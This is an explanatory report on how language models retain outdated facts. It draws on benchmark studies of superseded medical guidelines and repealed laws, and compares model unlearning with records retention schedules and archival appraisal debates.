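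Developers can also train the new guideline into the weights. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-4B with cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. They looked for current recommendations that the model rejected, recorded what it chose instead, and built training questions around the contrast. They put the same content into four formats. Short-answer, fill-in-the-blank and select-all-that-apply questions each deal with one patient. In extended matching, several patients share one list of possible answers, so the model has to tell similar cases apart.

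The main test used 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, in which the model had to infer a missing part of the tumour's stage. Accuracy rose from 57.6 percent to between 61.5 and 62.7 percent with the single-patient formats, and to 64.8 percent with extended matching. The untrained model reached only 59.6 percent when given retrieved passages. Much larger models without the special training did about as well as the best version, with GPT-5.4 at 65.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 67.3 percent.

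The gain cannot all be attributed to new guidance replacing old, because the model's preferred answer could be wrong without coming from any earlier guideline. By Huang and colleagues' count, going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only 2.5 percent of the test cases, or about 50. Extended matching raised accuracy on those from 56 to 62 percent, a gain of roughly three cases. The study gives good evidence that the format of training questions matters, but very little about whether the old rule still influences the model's answers.

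An outdated test can lower the score of an updated model. MedGUIDE, an older benchmark, includes questions on the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year. Only 43.8 percent of those questions still agree with the latest guideline. Every updated version of Qwen3-4B scored lower on them than the original model did, partly because the answer key was out of date.

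### Overruled cases and repealed statutes

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between missing and supplied text because it tests both on the same legal questions. Its 115 questions cover German provisions that changed after the tested models' training data ended. Since January 2025, for example, a tenant can object to the termination of a lease by email, where the law previously required a signed letter. Without supplied text, GPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version on 14 percent of questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 5 percent. Claude declined to answer 22 questions, as its instructions allowed, but otherwise the models mostly applied the old rule with confidence.

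Prior and colleagues then built a system that reads the date in the question and retrieves only provisions in force on that day. The share of full marks rose to 70–75 percent. With ordinary web search, the share was 17 percent for GPT-5.1 and 56 percent for Claude. For these amendments, the main problem was therefore that the models lacked the new text, and a dated collection of statutes solved most of it.

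However, the newest version of a rule is not always the one that applies. Suppose a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. German law did not allow this until August 2017, so the order was unlawful. On 113 questions of this type, GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome 50 percent of the time unaided, 47 percent with web search and 73 percent with either of two forms of date-filtered retrieval. A repealed provision can govern disputes for years, so lawyers need a model to retain it at a lower priority.

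Court decisions pose a further difficulty because the notice that a case has been overruled may be only a sentence or two in a very long opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion, which had a median length of about 17,600 words. When asked which case or cases it had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. When asked only to confirm that a named case had been overruled, GPT-5 wrongly denied it 55 times.

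Newer models may well do better, and the experiment tests only reading, so it doesn't show whether a model would rely on an overruled case in its advice. Ahmed and colleagues come closer to testing that with a benchmark that covers legal reversals such as the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Outdated legal documents overturned correct answers in all four open models they compared across fields.

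Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 questions about how one European Union act affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 percent correctly from memory and 97.5 percent with both acts in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 46.7 to 68.0 percent. Llama scored 62.1 percent on both explicit repeals and implicit ones, in which a new act displaces an old one without expressly repealing it. Gemini scored 98.8 percent on both. Molfetta and colleagues nevertheless single out implicit repeals as especially hard, citing Llama's score. The hard part of an implicit repeal is probably noticing that the newer act exists, which the models didn't have to do because the prompt included it.

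### What makes a notice usable

Many outdated documents carry a publication date, but it does little to help models answer correctly. For each of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a question dated before the change and again with a question dated after it. The dates alone had only a small effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A useful notice therefore gives the date when something stopped applying. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, tests for similar information by asking when a version of a statute took effect and which version was in force on a given day.

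Naming the replacement also helps models catch outdated citations. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied models that check whether another system's answers cite current documents. The test documents were internet technical standards, whose publisher records which standard replaced which. Four models caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations when given the correct entry from that record, but between 31 and 46 when given only the texts of the old and new standards.

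A record with gaps can be worse than no record. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 affected citations from the texts alone, but only one with the faulty record. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, raised this only to six. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches, but also the false alarms the model had made without the record. An organisation that publishes a list of withdrawals should therefore state what the list covers, and developers shouldn't treat a missing entry as proof that a document is current.

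Many changes are partial, which makes their scope easy to get wrong. Some internet standards amend an older one and leave it in force. Working from the texts alone, Shah and colleagues' models wrongly reported the older standard as replaced in 6 to 9 of 48 such cases, always where the two titles were nearly identical. Journals face a similar problem when they withdraw one analysis and let the rest of an article stand. Labelling the whole article as retracted or not would either discard sound results or leave the bad one in use, so the notice has to identify the figure, claim or paragraph that no longer holds.

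A notice that a guideline has been replaced also has to state where the replacement applies. If a Korean society revises its obesity guideline, doctors in another country may still be right to follow their own society's older one. A search system that prefers the most recent document could give a patient advice written for a different health system. A model can't even try to decide which body's notice has authority unless the notice names the issuing body and the country.

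None of this helps if software can't read the notice. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions of its federal statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official web pages behind their 87 medical reversals, 48 blocked automated access or were unavailable. Medical guidelines also lack a reliable record of which ones replaced which. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 compare titles, organisations and other details to decide whether one guideline revised another, and they discarded the doubtful pairs.

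Some changes produce no notice. The list that Zhang and colleagues used includes a case only if a majority of the Supreme Court explicitly stated that it was overruling that case. The Court can also narrow a precedent step by step until little of it remains, and the list omits such cases. Lawyers learn about them from later decisions and commentary. A system that checks citations only against the list would accept them all as good law.

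## How retention schedules set expiry dates

Even after a clear notice that a new guideline has replaced an old one, someone still has to decide what should happen to the old one, and when. Records managers, who look after an organisation's files, make both decisions in advance. Their retention schedules apply one rule to a whole class of records, so nobody has to decide about each document as it ages. A developer could in principle write similar rules for what a model has learned.

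### The parts of a schedule

US federal agencies draft their own schedules, which the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has to approve. NARA also issues General Records Schedules for records that most agencies have, such as contracts and login files. Its *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) explains how to write an entry. The entry for privacy complaints in *General Records Schedule 4.2* (2023) is a simple example.

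An entry starts with a record series, a group of records that concern the same subject or come from the same activity. Here the series is all the privacy complaints an agency receives, with its replies. The entry then gives the closing date (records managers call it the cutoff), which is the date or event that starts the retention period. A complaint's closing date is the day the agency resolves it or refers it elsewhere. The retention period is three years, and the disposition, what happens to a record when its period ends, is destruction. A complaint resolved in May 2026 is therefore due for destruction in May 2029, unless the agency still needs it. Records with lasting value go to the National Archives instead, usually 15 to 30 years after their closing date.

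A legal hold is an order or duty that suspends destruction, for example during a lawsuit. If a court orders the agency to keep the complaint past May 2029, the agency must notify the National Archives within 30 days but doesn't need its approval.

The last part is proof of destruction. For classified and other controlled records, agencies keep forms that document who received each item, where it went and when someone destroyed it. These forms are records too, so they have their own entry in the retention schedule. One option under that entry is to destroy the forms two years after anyone last wrote on them.

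An agency may not destroy a record until an approved schedule allows it, and it must treat any record without a schedule as permanent. Similarly, what an AI model has learned stays in its weights by default unless its developers decide to remove it, though no law requires them to keep it.

The National Archives also warns agencies about vague closing dates. "Destroy when no longer needed" leaves the decision to individual employees, some of whom keep records too long while others destroy them too early. Tying destruction to the closure of an office or programme is also bad practice, because it can keep records long after anyone needs them. A closing date of "until we retire the model" for training influence has the same weakness. Retirement depends on the developer's commercial plans, and a treatment recommendation can be out of date long before the model is retired.

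### Time, events and replacement

Under General Records Schedule 4.2 and the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023), which covers computer security, a retention period can start when a record is created, when a later event occurs or when a newer version arrives. Several entries also let an agency keep a record longer if it still needs it.

| Trigger | Record | When to destroy it |
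|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Full copies of network traffic | At 72 hours old |
| Elapsed time | Cybersecurity event logs | At 30 months old |
| Event | Login records for highly sensitive systems | 6 years after the password changes or the account ends |
| Event | Files on freedom-of-information requests | 6 years after the agency's final action or 3 years after the final court ruling, whichever is later |
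| Replacement | Combination to a safe | When it is superseded or obsolete |
| Replacement | Privacy assessment of a computer system | 3 years after a newer assessment comes out |
| Replacement | Full backup of a system | When the second later backup passes its check, or when nobody needs the old one for recovery, whichever is later |

Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to automate, because software needs only the creation date. It works well for network traffic, which loses most of its value within days, but poorly for facts about office-holders. A model that dropped every prime minister's name after five years would lose one who was still in office in her sixth year and keep naming one who had resigned after seven weeks.

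Retention periods that start at an event need more care, since two periods of equal length can end decades apart. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.1, General Technology Management Records* (2024) explains that agencies can't simply keep all their technology records for five years because the five years start at different points. Records of an infrastructure project last until five years after the project ends, but records of how a system was developed last until five years after the system is replaced or shut down. If a project finishes in 2020 and the system it supported runs until 2035, an agency can destroy the project records in 2025 and the development records in 2040.

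The National Archives classes replacement as one kind of event. This section treats it separately because someone has to notice the newer version and check that it covers the same ground, and the previous section described models and citation checkers failing to do this. Under the backup entry, an agency keeps the old copy until a second later copy has passed its check, so it never depends on a single untested replacement. A developer could likewise keep an earlier version of a model in reserve until tests show that the updated one gives the new answer reliably.

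Some agencies specify separately when to close records and how long to keep them afterward. Washington Headquarters Services' *1600 Series General IT Management* (2026), a Defense Department schedule, instructs staff to close a system's development records when a newer system arrives and destroy them five years later. In between, the records exist but are no longer in active use. Closing and destroying records correspond closely to demotion and erasure. A model could stop presenting a recommendation as current on its closing date, and the developer could decide separately whether to ever erase it.

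### The 2026 memorandum on AI materials

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of 21 August 2026, applies these rules to AI. It covers federal agencies and their contractors but not the training data that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic collect for their own models.

Using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. An employee who asks for background information and never uses the answer has probably not created one, but an AI-written meeting summary probably becomes a record once it circulates among colleagues. The memorandum's list of likely records includes two items that bear directly on training influence: copies of agency records that an agency uses to train AI, and algorithms, models or code that the agency writes or commissions. Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are probably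 not records unless an agency or its contractor significantly modifies them.

If AI materials count as records, an agency may destroy them only under an approved schedule. Most of the paperwork already has one. For instance, the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019) covers design and test documents, which agencies must keep until five years after the system ends or is replaced by a newer one. But the general schedules do not yet cover records about the training of AI, including datasets that an agency manages separately and solely for training. The National Archives is considering whether to add them. Until it does, an agency that wants to destroy such data must submit its own schedule and keep the data until that schedule is approved.

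Suppose an agency copies ten years of closed benefit cases into a training set, then destroys the original files when their retention period ends. The copies count as separate records because they serve a different purpose, and if no schedule covers them, the agency has to keep them. The claimants' personal details would then survive only in the training set.

The memorandum recommends item 020 of General Records Schedule 5.2 for some AI records, but it states separately that the general schedules leave out training data. An agency that relied on item 020 for a training set would therefore be taking a risk. The item covers intermediary records, which exist only to create a later record. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* gives the example of a data set extracted from one system to feed another. A training set resembles that, with the model as the final record. In the version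 in the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), an agency destroys intermediary records once the final record exists or once it no longer needs them, whichever is later.

The memorandum assigns in-house AI software, including algorithms, to item 012 of General Records Schedule 3.1, which fits language models poorly. Under that item, agencies delete a program once they have deleted the related master file, the main body of data the program works with. The National Archives reasons that software is worth as much as the records it goes with, as when a program for searching one database becomes useless once the database is gone. The item fits language models poorly because a model works just as well after someone deletes its training data.

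If the training data counted as the master file, item 012 would require the agency to delete the model when it deleted the data, unless it still needed the model. However, the item covers only software that exists solely to use or maintain a master file, and a language model is not such software. The memorandum does not settle this question, or whether an agency that continues training a commercial model has modified it enough to make it a record. The test for a record is whether the coding is unique, and further training changes the weights but usually not the code.

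### Holds and duties to keep

The best-known legal hold on AI data came from the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In January 2025, Ona T. Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, denied the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that provide for deletion. By May it had not said whether it would take such steps without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law required deletion.

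The judge wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In August she approved a plan for sampling them, as MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reports. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under an agreement that the two sides filed on 9 October, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

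When the order ended, OpenAI agreed to keep the logs it had already saved under it, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains that the publishers had named. A chat that someone in Chicago deleted in June 2025 therefore stayed in storage, but OpenAI no longer had to keep one deleted in Berlin that month.

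Companies can keep deleted chats longer than the usual 30 days even when no lawsuit requires it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compiled the retention periods in companies' policies as of September 2025. Anthropic kept conversations on which a user had given feedback for up to ten years, and prompts that its safety software had flagged for up to two. Google kept chats that human reviewers had examined for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. These policies already work much like a retention schedule, because clicking a thumbs-up button moves a conversation into a series with a longer retention period.

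Wang's order concerned stored logs and did not mention weights. A court could also want a model as evidence, for example to test whether it reproduces newspaper articles, and removing the articles' influence would then alter the evidence. The developer could store a copy of the old weights for the court and correct the version that people use, since a hold suspends destruction but need not require anyone to keep relying on the material.

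Some laws require record-keeping before any dispute arises. The EU AI Act's *Article 18* applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration that the system conforms to the law for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Neither duty applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

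Both articles cover records about a system, and neither requires the provider to keep the model itself available. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) describes the records and the model as following different timelines. Siddiqui had earlier found a median of about 16 months from release to retirement among 22 retired models from three companies. If a hiring system went on the market in January 2028 with a newly released model of that median lifespan, the provider would have to keep the documentation until January 2038, but the model would be gone by mid-2029. If a rejected applicant challenged the decision in 2031, the national authorities could still ask the provider for the documentation, but perhaps nobody could run the same model on her application again.

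The model's successor may be a poor substitute. Ku and Siddiqui report that Llama 3.3 70B and the replacement its hosting company recommended, gpt-oss-120b, reached different decisions in 19 of 50 approve-or-decline cases. Ku made the comparison from Siddiqui's earlier test data. The two models ran with different settings, which may account for some of the difference.

The AI Act's periods are also only minimums. A US schedule normally requires an agency to keep a record until a certain date and then destroy it promptly. Articles 18 and 19 of the Act do not require anything to be destroyed, so any limit on how long personal data may be kept has to come from other law, chiefly the GDPR.

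### A schedule for the four examples

The following schedule illustrates how a developer might apply the format to a model. No organisation uses it, and the periods are invented, except the 30-day period, which matches Anthropic's current practice for stored chats.

| Series | Closing date | Period | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about who holds a public office | A successor takes office | None | Demotion |
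| Treatment recommendations from a named medical body | The same body publishes a replacement for the same patients | None, unless the body sets a changeover period | Demotion in tools for doctors, suppression in an app for patients |
| Conversations that a user opened to training | The user deletes the conversation | 30 days for the stored copy, 12 months for models trained on it | Destruction of the stored copy, erasure from the models |
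| The assumption that a wife owes her husband obedience | None that anyone could date | Review every five years | Demotion that extends to the model's advice |

The prime minister is the easiest case, because the closing date is public and the same rule works for every office. Vietnam's reform of its provinces would also need only one entry, which would set 1 July 2025 as the closing date for thousands of old addresses. The treatment entry names the issuing body and the patients covered, so that a Korean guideline does not replace a British one and a partial revision closes only the part it changes.

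The conversation needs two retention periods, 30 days for the stored chat and twelve months for its influence, because the chat is stored separately from the model it influenced. Twelve months would give the developer time to train a new model without the chat. The limit would also matter in practice, since at least half of the models in Siddiqui's count were retired more than twelve months after release. A court order like Wang's would suspend the 30-day period, and a court could suspend the twelve-month period if it wanted the model as evidence.

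The moral attitude has no usable trigger for expiry, because we can't tell from its age whether it is outdated, no event ended it, and no organization publishes the current version. A schedule can only set a date for reviewing it. The rules for retention schedules provide a precedent, since an agency must review a schedule every five years once the schedule is ten years old.

### From records to weights

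Destroying a complaint file is simple because the file is a separate object in a known place. Records managers also face a harder task called culling, which means picking short-lived documents out of a series that also contains long-lived or permanent ones. The National Archives advises careful analysis before culling, because the cost depends on how easily staff can identify and reach the documents. Staff can't do either with a single conversation in a model's weights, because it has no location there.

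The advice for avoiding culling, which is to keep short-term and long-term material separate from the start, carries over better. A developer would keep facts that are likely to change outside the model's weights where possible, and supply them from a dated collection when a question depends on them. The German statutes in the previous section were handled this way. A repealed provision in such a collection has a location, a period of validity and an owner, so an ordinary schedule can cover it. But a developer can't keep every changeable fact out of the training data, since the names of prime ministers appear in almost any newspaper.

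Under General Records Schedule 3.2, an agency destroys the backup of a temporary file once it has deleted the original or made a newer backup, unless it still needs the old one. This works because the agency owns its backups and knows where they are. The rule would be harder to apply to models that other companies build from a published model, because these are not identical copies, the first developer's schedule does not bind their owners, and many have no documented origin.

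Destroying a record also serves a different purpose from erasing its influence. Agencies may destroy intermediary records because the final record already contains what mattered in them. If an official summarises 400 survey forms in a report and then shreds the forms, she can do without them because they have already influenced the report. Training data likewise influence a model before they are discarded, and the memorandum of August 2026 treats them in much the same way. It lists data that an agency must return to a vendor after training as probably not a federal record, and it sets no rule for what the model retains afterwards. A user who asks for erasure wants a document's effects to end with the document, which records managers have never promised.

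A retention schedule can still cover the separate objects around a model, including the stored conversations, the next training set, the search collection and the file of weights as a whole. Removing an expired conversation from the next training set helps if the new model starts from scratch, but much less if it starts from the old weights or learns from the old model's answers. The developer can set a date for erasing a stored conversation and prove that it destroyed the copy, but a model that learned from the conversation stays the same unless someone retrains or alters it.

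## How archivists decide what keeps its value

A retention schedule sends most records to destruction and a few to an archive. Archivists call choosing those few "appraisal", and for a century they have argued about how to do it and whether it is their job. The argument matters for models because an outdated fact can still be useful. If a medical body replaced a treatment recommendation in 2019, nobody should follow the old one today, but a court may need it to decide whether a doctor acted properly in 2015.

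### Jenkinson's case against choosing

Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office wrote his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) after the First World War had produced, by one estimate, as many records as the office already held. He still did not want archivists to discard any of them. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) traces this to his view of what makes records good evidence. A clerk who files a letter about a grain shipment is thinking about the shipment, not about historians. The letter may contain mistakes or lies, but nobody wrote it to influence posterity. Jenkinson called this impartiality. An archivist who chooses which files to keep introduces a judgement about posterity that the clerk did not make.

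Selection also breaks the connections between documents. Hohmann (2016) explains in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* that office procedures leave traces across many documents, so each one depends on the others for its meaning. A letter refusing a pension, for example, makes little sense without the application it answers. Jenkinson accepted the weeding of exact duplicates but otherwise left destruction to the office that created the records. He thought its staff should keep enough that, if they all vanished, their successors could carry on the work with little trouble. He doubted that anyone could predict what future historians would need, and he expected historians who gave advice to favour their own subjects.

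Jenkinson's rule leaves the decision to the office that created the records, which may have its own reasons to destroy them. Terry Cook, a senior archivist at the National Archives of Canada, objects in *What is Past is Prologue* (1997) that the rule would have allowed President Nixon to destroy unfavourable evidence of what he did in office. A developer that alone decided what its models should forget could likewise make them forget the lawsuits against it.

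### Schellenberg's two kinds of value

The US National Archives inherited about a million metres of federal records when it opened in 1934, and by 1943 the government was producing another 600,000 metres a year. Theodore Schellenberg, who wrote the archive's guide to appraisal, dismissed Jenkinson as "an old fossil". Schellenberg (1956) argues in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* that no government can afford to keep everything, and that scholars could not find their way through the records if it did.

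Schellenberg distinguishes two kinds of value. Primary value is a record's usefulness to the agency that created it, for its administrative, financial, legal and operating work. Secondary value is its usefulness to other agencies and private users, and it can last long after the agency has finished with the record. Secondary value is evidential if the record shows how the agency was organised and what it did, and informational if the record contains information about the people, things and conditions the agency dealt with. The file on a 1930s farm loan, for example, lost its primary value some time after the farmer repaid the loan. It may still have evidential value because it shows how officials decided who got credit, and informational value because it describes the farm.

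For informational value, Schellenberg proposes tests of uniqueness, form and importance. Information is unique if no other source provides it as completely and usably. Form covers how concentrated and well arranged the information is. Importance comes last because it is largely guesswork. The original US census returns from 1790 to 1880 illustrate the uniqueness test. Published statistics contain most of what scholars want from the returns, but they leave out names, which may be the only way for someone tracing where an immigrant group settled to identify its members.

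Age counts in a record's favour under this test, because an old record is more likely to be the only surviving source. Archivists in several countries therefore proposed keeping everything made before a certain date: 1700 in Germany, 1750 in England, 1830 in France and 1861 in Italy. A developer who removed text from a training set just because it was old would be doing the opposite.

Schellenberg's method requires archivists to estimate what researchers will want. The German archivist Hans Booms objected that this would take clairvoyance. The American archivist Gerald Ham complained that the method made archivists follow every change of fashion in historical writing. Schellenberg himself warned that appraisal standards can never be exact and that nobody should treat them as final.

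### Cook's macroappraisal

In macroappraisal, Cook's alternative, archivists judge the functions that produce records before the records themselves. The National Archives of Canada introduced it in 1991. Its successor, Library and Archives Canada, reports in *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records* that it still uses an updated version.

In the procedure Cook (2001) describes in *Appraisal Methodology*, the archivist first judges how important a government programme is, using such things as the laws behind it, its budget and its influence on Canadian society. The archivist then finds out which office does the most important work and where the programme deals with the public. From this the archivist forms a hypothesis about where the critical records are and how many of them would document the programme adequately, then tests it by spot-checking files.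 The archivist also looks for gaps between what the programme was supposed to do and what it did, so that later researchers have more than the official version.

Appraising records by function rather than by department exposes duplication. Four Canadian departments held records on home insulation programmes, and archivists who looked at each department separately would probably have taken in four sets instead of one. The archives also recommended keeping tax records and approved destroying routine case files on unemployment insurance and pensions, because the tax records already covered the basic information about people in those files.

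Macroappraisal still involves the guesswork that Booms and Ham disliked. Tschan points out that deciding which functions matter is also a value judgement, just at a higher level.

A developer with billions of web pages would have to work in a similar way, since nobody can appraise them one by one. For a health app, the developer could decide that treatment advice matters most, identify the bodies that issue guidelines, and spot-check whether the training set contains their current versions. But macroappraisal shows only where to focus, because an important function can produce many outdated statements, and those about treatment can do the most harm.

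### Rapport's proposal for periodic review

*No Grandfather Clause* (Rapport, 1981) applies the question of what an archive should accept to the records it already holds. Leonard Rapport, an archivist at the US National Archives, thought every public archive held records that it would refuse if someone offered them today, and he saw no reason to keep them.

Some records had been accepted after a bad appraisal, and others had met standards that later changed. Many had never been properly appraised. The National Archives took 400 feet of files from the chief lawyer of a First World War railway agency because the agency had to leave its premises within weeks, and an official recommended studying them later. Rapport did so more than forty years afterward, found nothing worth keeping, and recommended destroying all the files. Storing them in the main building would have cost at least $4,000 a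 year.

Rapport thought such records survive because archivists rarely get into trouble for keeping something, while colleagues long remember one who threw away the wrong thing. He therefore wanted archives to justify keeping each group of records every 20, 25 or 30 years, and to remove any they couldn't justify. The interval would give an archive time to publish descriptions of its holdings and see who used them, though it could correct an obvious mistake sooner.

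The reviewer would ask whether the archive would accept the records today, and whether it was reasonable, not just conceivable, to expect that anyone with a serious purpose would ever request them. If the answer was no, the reviewer would also consider how much a researcher would be harmed if that judgement proved wrong. Because destruction is final, Rapport suggested that a staff panel could question the reviewer and hear objections from colleagues and outsiders. An ombudsman could defend the records and check the reviewer's reasoning against the files.

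Rapport's main example is the Wage Adjustment Board, which dealt with pay in the American building industry during the Second World War. In 1946 a competent archivist judged almost 700 feet of its records worth keeping. The National Archives reconsidered and took in only 175 feet. In the 1970s another archivist reviewed those at Rapport's request and cut them to 24 feet. Rapport then looked at the remainder himself and thought less than half of it would be enough. Two former members of the board had published its history in 1950, and Rapport doubted that any scholar had used the records since.

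The example shows how far competent archivists can differ, but it does not establish that the last of them was right. Rapport also conceded that under his system a series could pass any number of reviews and still disappear after failing one. If each review independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a valuable series, reviews every 25 years would eliminate about a third of such series in two centuries. Rapport replied that officials destroy most public records before they reach an archive, by whatever standards apply at their only appraisal.

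### Benedict's reply and Powell's narrower case

Karen Benedict, the archivist of an American insurance company, made that disagreement between archivists central to *Invitation to a Bonfire* (1984). She argued that a later reviewer can only disagree with an earlier one, not discover that the earlier one was wrong. Because ideas about what matters keep changing, she thought regular review would lead archivists to destroy lasting records by temporary standards.

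She also rejected past use as a measure of value. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie wrote *Montaillou*, a celebrated history of a medieval French village, from records that archivists would have destroyed centuries earlier if they had judged them by demand. Low use may also mean only that the catalogue is poor. She objected to Rapport's weighing of value against cost because it could lead archivists to discard a large collection before a smaller and less valuable one. Her practical worry was that once archivists volunteer to discard holdings to save space, the administrators who control budgets will expect it whenever money is short.

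Benedict still allowed an archive to review its holdings if its standards had been generally unsound, or as a last resort in a crisis of space or money. She also favoured reviewing old records when related new ones arrive, since the new ones may make the old ones redundant.

Sheila Powell, who was responsible for immigration records at the National Archives of Canada, takes a position between the two in *Archival Reappraisal* (1991), drawing on a decision that had gone wrong. In 1987 the archives had agreed to take several categories of immigrants' case files, plus a sample of nearly all the rest. Between February 1989 and November 1990 it received 57 metres of paper files and 313 reels of microfilm, mostly from a few of the 65 overseas offices that would eventually send files. Much of the material was of doubtful value.

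The archivist who made the decision worked in a hurry and without adequate information about the immigration department's databases. She was also afraid to discard much, because a public inquiry was investigating accusations, which proved unfounded, that the archives had deliberately destroyed the files of Nazi immigrants, and a lawsuit over FBI files had recently put American archivists under similar pressure. The sample consisted of everyone whose surname began with F, although some languages have no F and the department filed its cases by number.

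Powell concluded that an archive should reappraise records when it finds that the first decision was wrong or incomplete, or when it learns of better records of the same activity. It should do so only if the cause of the original mistake is gone or can be fixed. The review should be a fresh appraisal based on what the archive has learned since, not on how many researchers asked for the files. In this case the databases already held most of the statistical information, so she expected to recommend that the archives stop taking most of the sample.

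This answers part of Benedict's objection. If an archivist in 1990 knows about a database that her predecessor in 1987 did not, her decision rests on better information and not merely on different taste. The decision about the Wage Adjustment Board's records is harder to defend this way, because the only source Rapport reports as making them redundant is a history that had been in print since 1950.

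### Superseded facts in a model

Schellenberg's distinction explains why a system should usually demote a superseded fact rather than erase it. The old treatment recommendation lost its primary value, guiding treatment, when the medical body replaced it, but it kept its secondary value. An auditor still needs it to check whether a hospital followed the rules of the time, and a historian needs it to explain why so many patients took a certain drug.

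The uniqueness test weakens this argument. The old guideline probably survives in a library or on the publisher's website, so erasing it from a model would not destroy the only copy. Secondary value is a good reason to keep the document somewhere, but a weaker reason to keep its influence in the weights. Models are also unreliable archives, as Guan and colleagues found when they asked about earlier guidelines. Demotion is mostly a convenience for a doctor reading an old chart, who would not have to look up the recommendation. For an audit or a lawsuit, someone should check the original.

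Secondary value counts for less with the deleted conversation. Historians might one day value millions of ordinary chats as they now value census returns, but the benefit would go to other people, and the user has withdrawn her permission. Archivists can use appraisal theory to assess what would be lost by honouring her request, but not to decide whether she has a right to make it.

### Shelf space and misleading answers

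Much of the archivists' argument is about space and money. An unread box takes up a shelf but misleads nobody. A model's file of weights is the same size whether or not it retains a former prime minister's name, and outdated influence does harm by making the model's answers wrong. Rapport took decades without a request as a sign that records could be discarded. In a model, an outdated fact that nobody asks about does little harm, and the most urgent facts to correct are those that come up in thousands of conversations a day.

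Archives also preserve context that training can lose. A reader who opens a folder marked 2012 can see that the guideline inside is old, and may find the letter announcing its replacement in the same box, whereas a model may have learned the recommendation without its date. Jenkinson's point about the connections between documents is therefore a reason for developers to keep dates and replacement notices attached to training text, including text they do not plan to remove.

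Benedict's strongest objection is weaker against demotion, because a developer can reverse a demotion if later reviewers disagree. The objection applies fully if the developer erases a document's influence and also destroys the last copy of the document. Rapport's panel and ombudsman would be justified in that case, but they would be excessive for handling a change of prime minister.

His interval of 20 to 30 years is far too long for models, since developers retire many of them within two years. Training collections can last longer because developers reuse them. The best time to review a collection is probably when a developer assembles data for a new model. Benedict similarly recommended reviewing old records when related ones arrive. Powell's condition also applies here. If a developer missed a replaced guideline because its list of replacements had gaps, it will probably miss the guideline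 again in a second review that uses the same list.

### Training data as an archive

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) compares training data with archives and describes how the Hoover Archives in California chooses its material. Committees set the mission and a policy on what to collect. Professional curators then judge whether a collection fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what value it will have for future generations. Finally, staff go through individual folders or documents and may discard any that are irrelevant or would invade someone's privacy. Jo and Gebru found nothing comparable in machine learning and acknowledge that such reviews would add cost and delay.

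*An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats the large text collections used to train language models as informal archives that shape what knowledge people can reach. On this view, a developer who filters web pages is making the same kind of value judgements as an archivist, even if no one calls the filtering appraisal.

When an archive destroys a unique document, the document is gone, which is why Benedict urged caution. When a dataset is withdrawn, however, copies remain. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that researchers could still obtain copies and modified versions and were still publishing work based on them.

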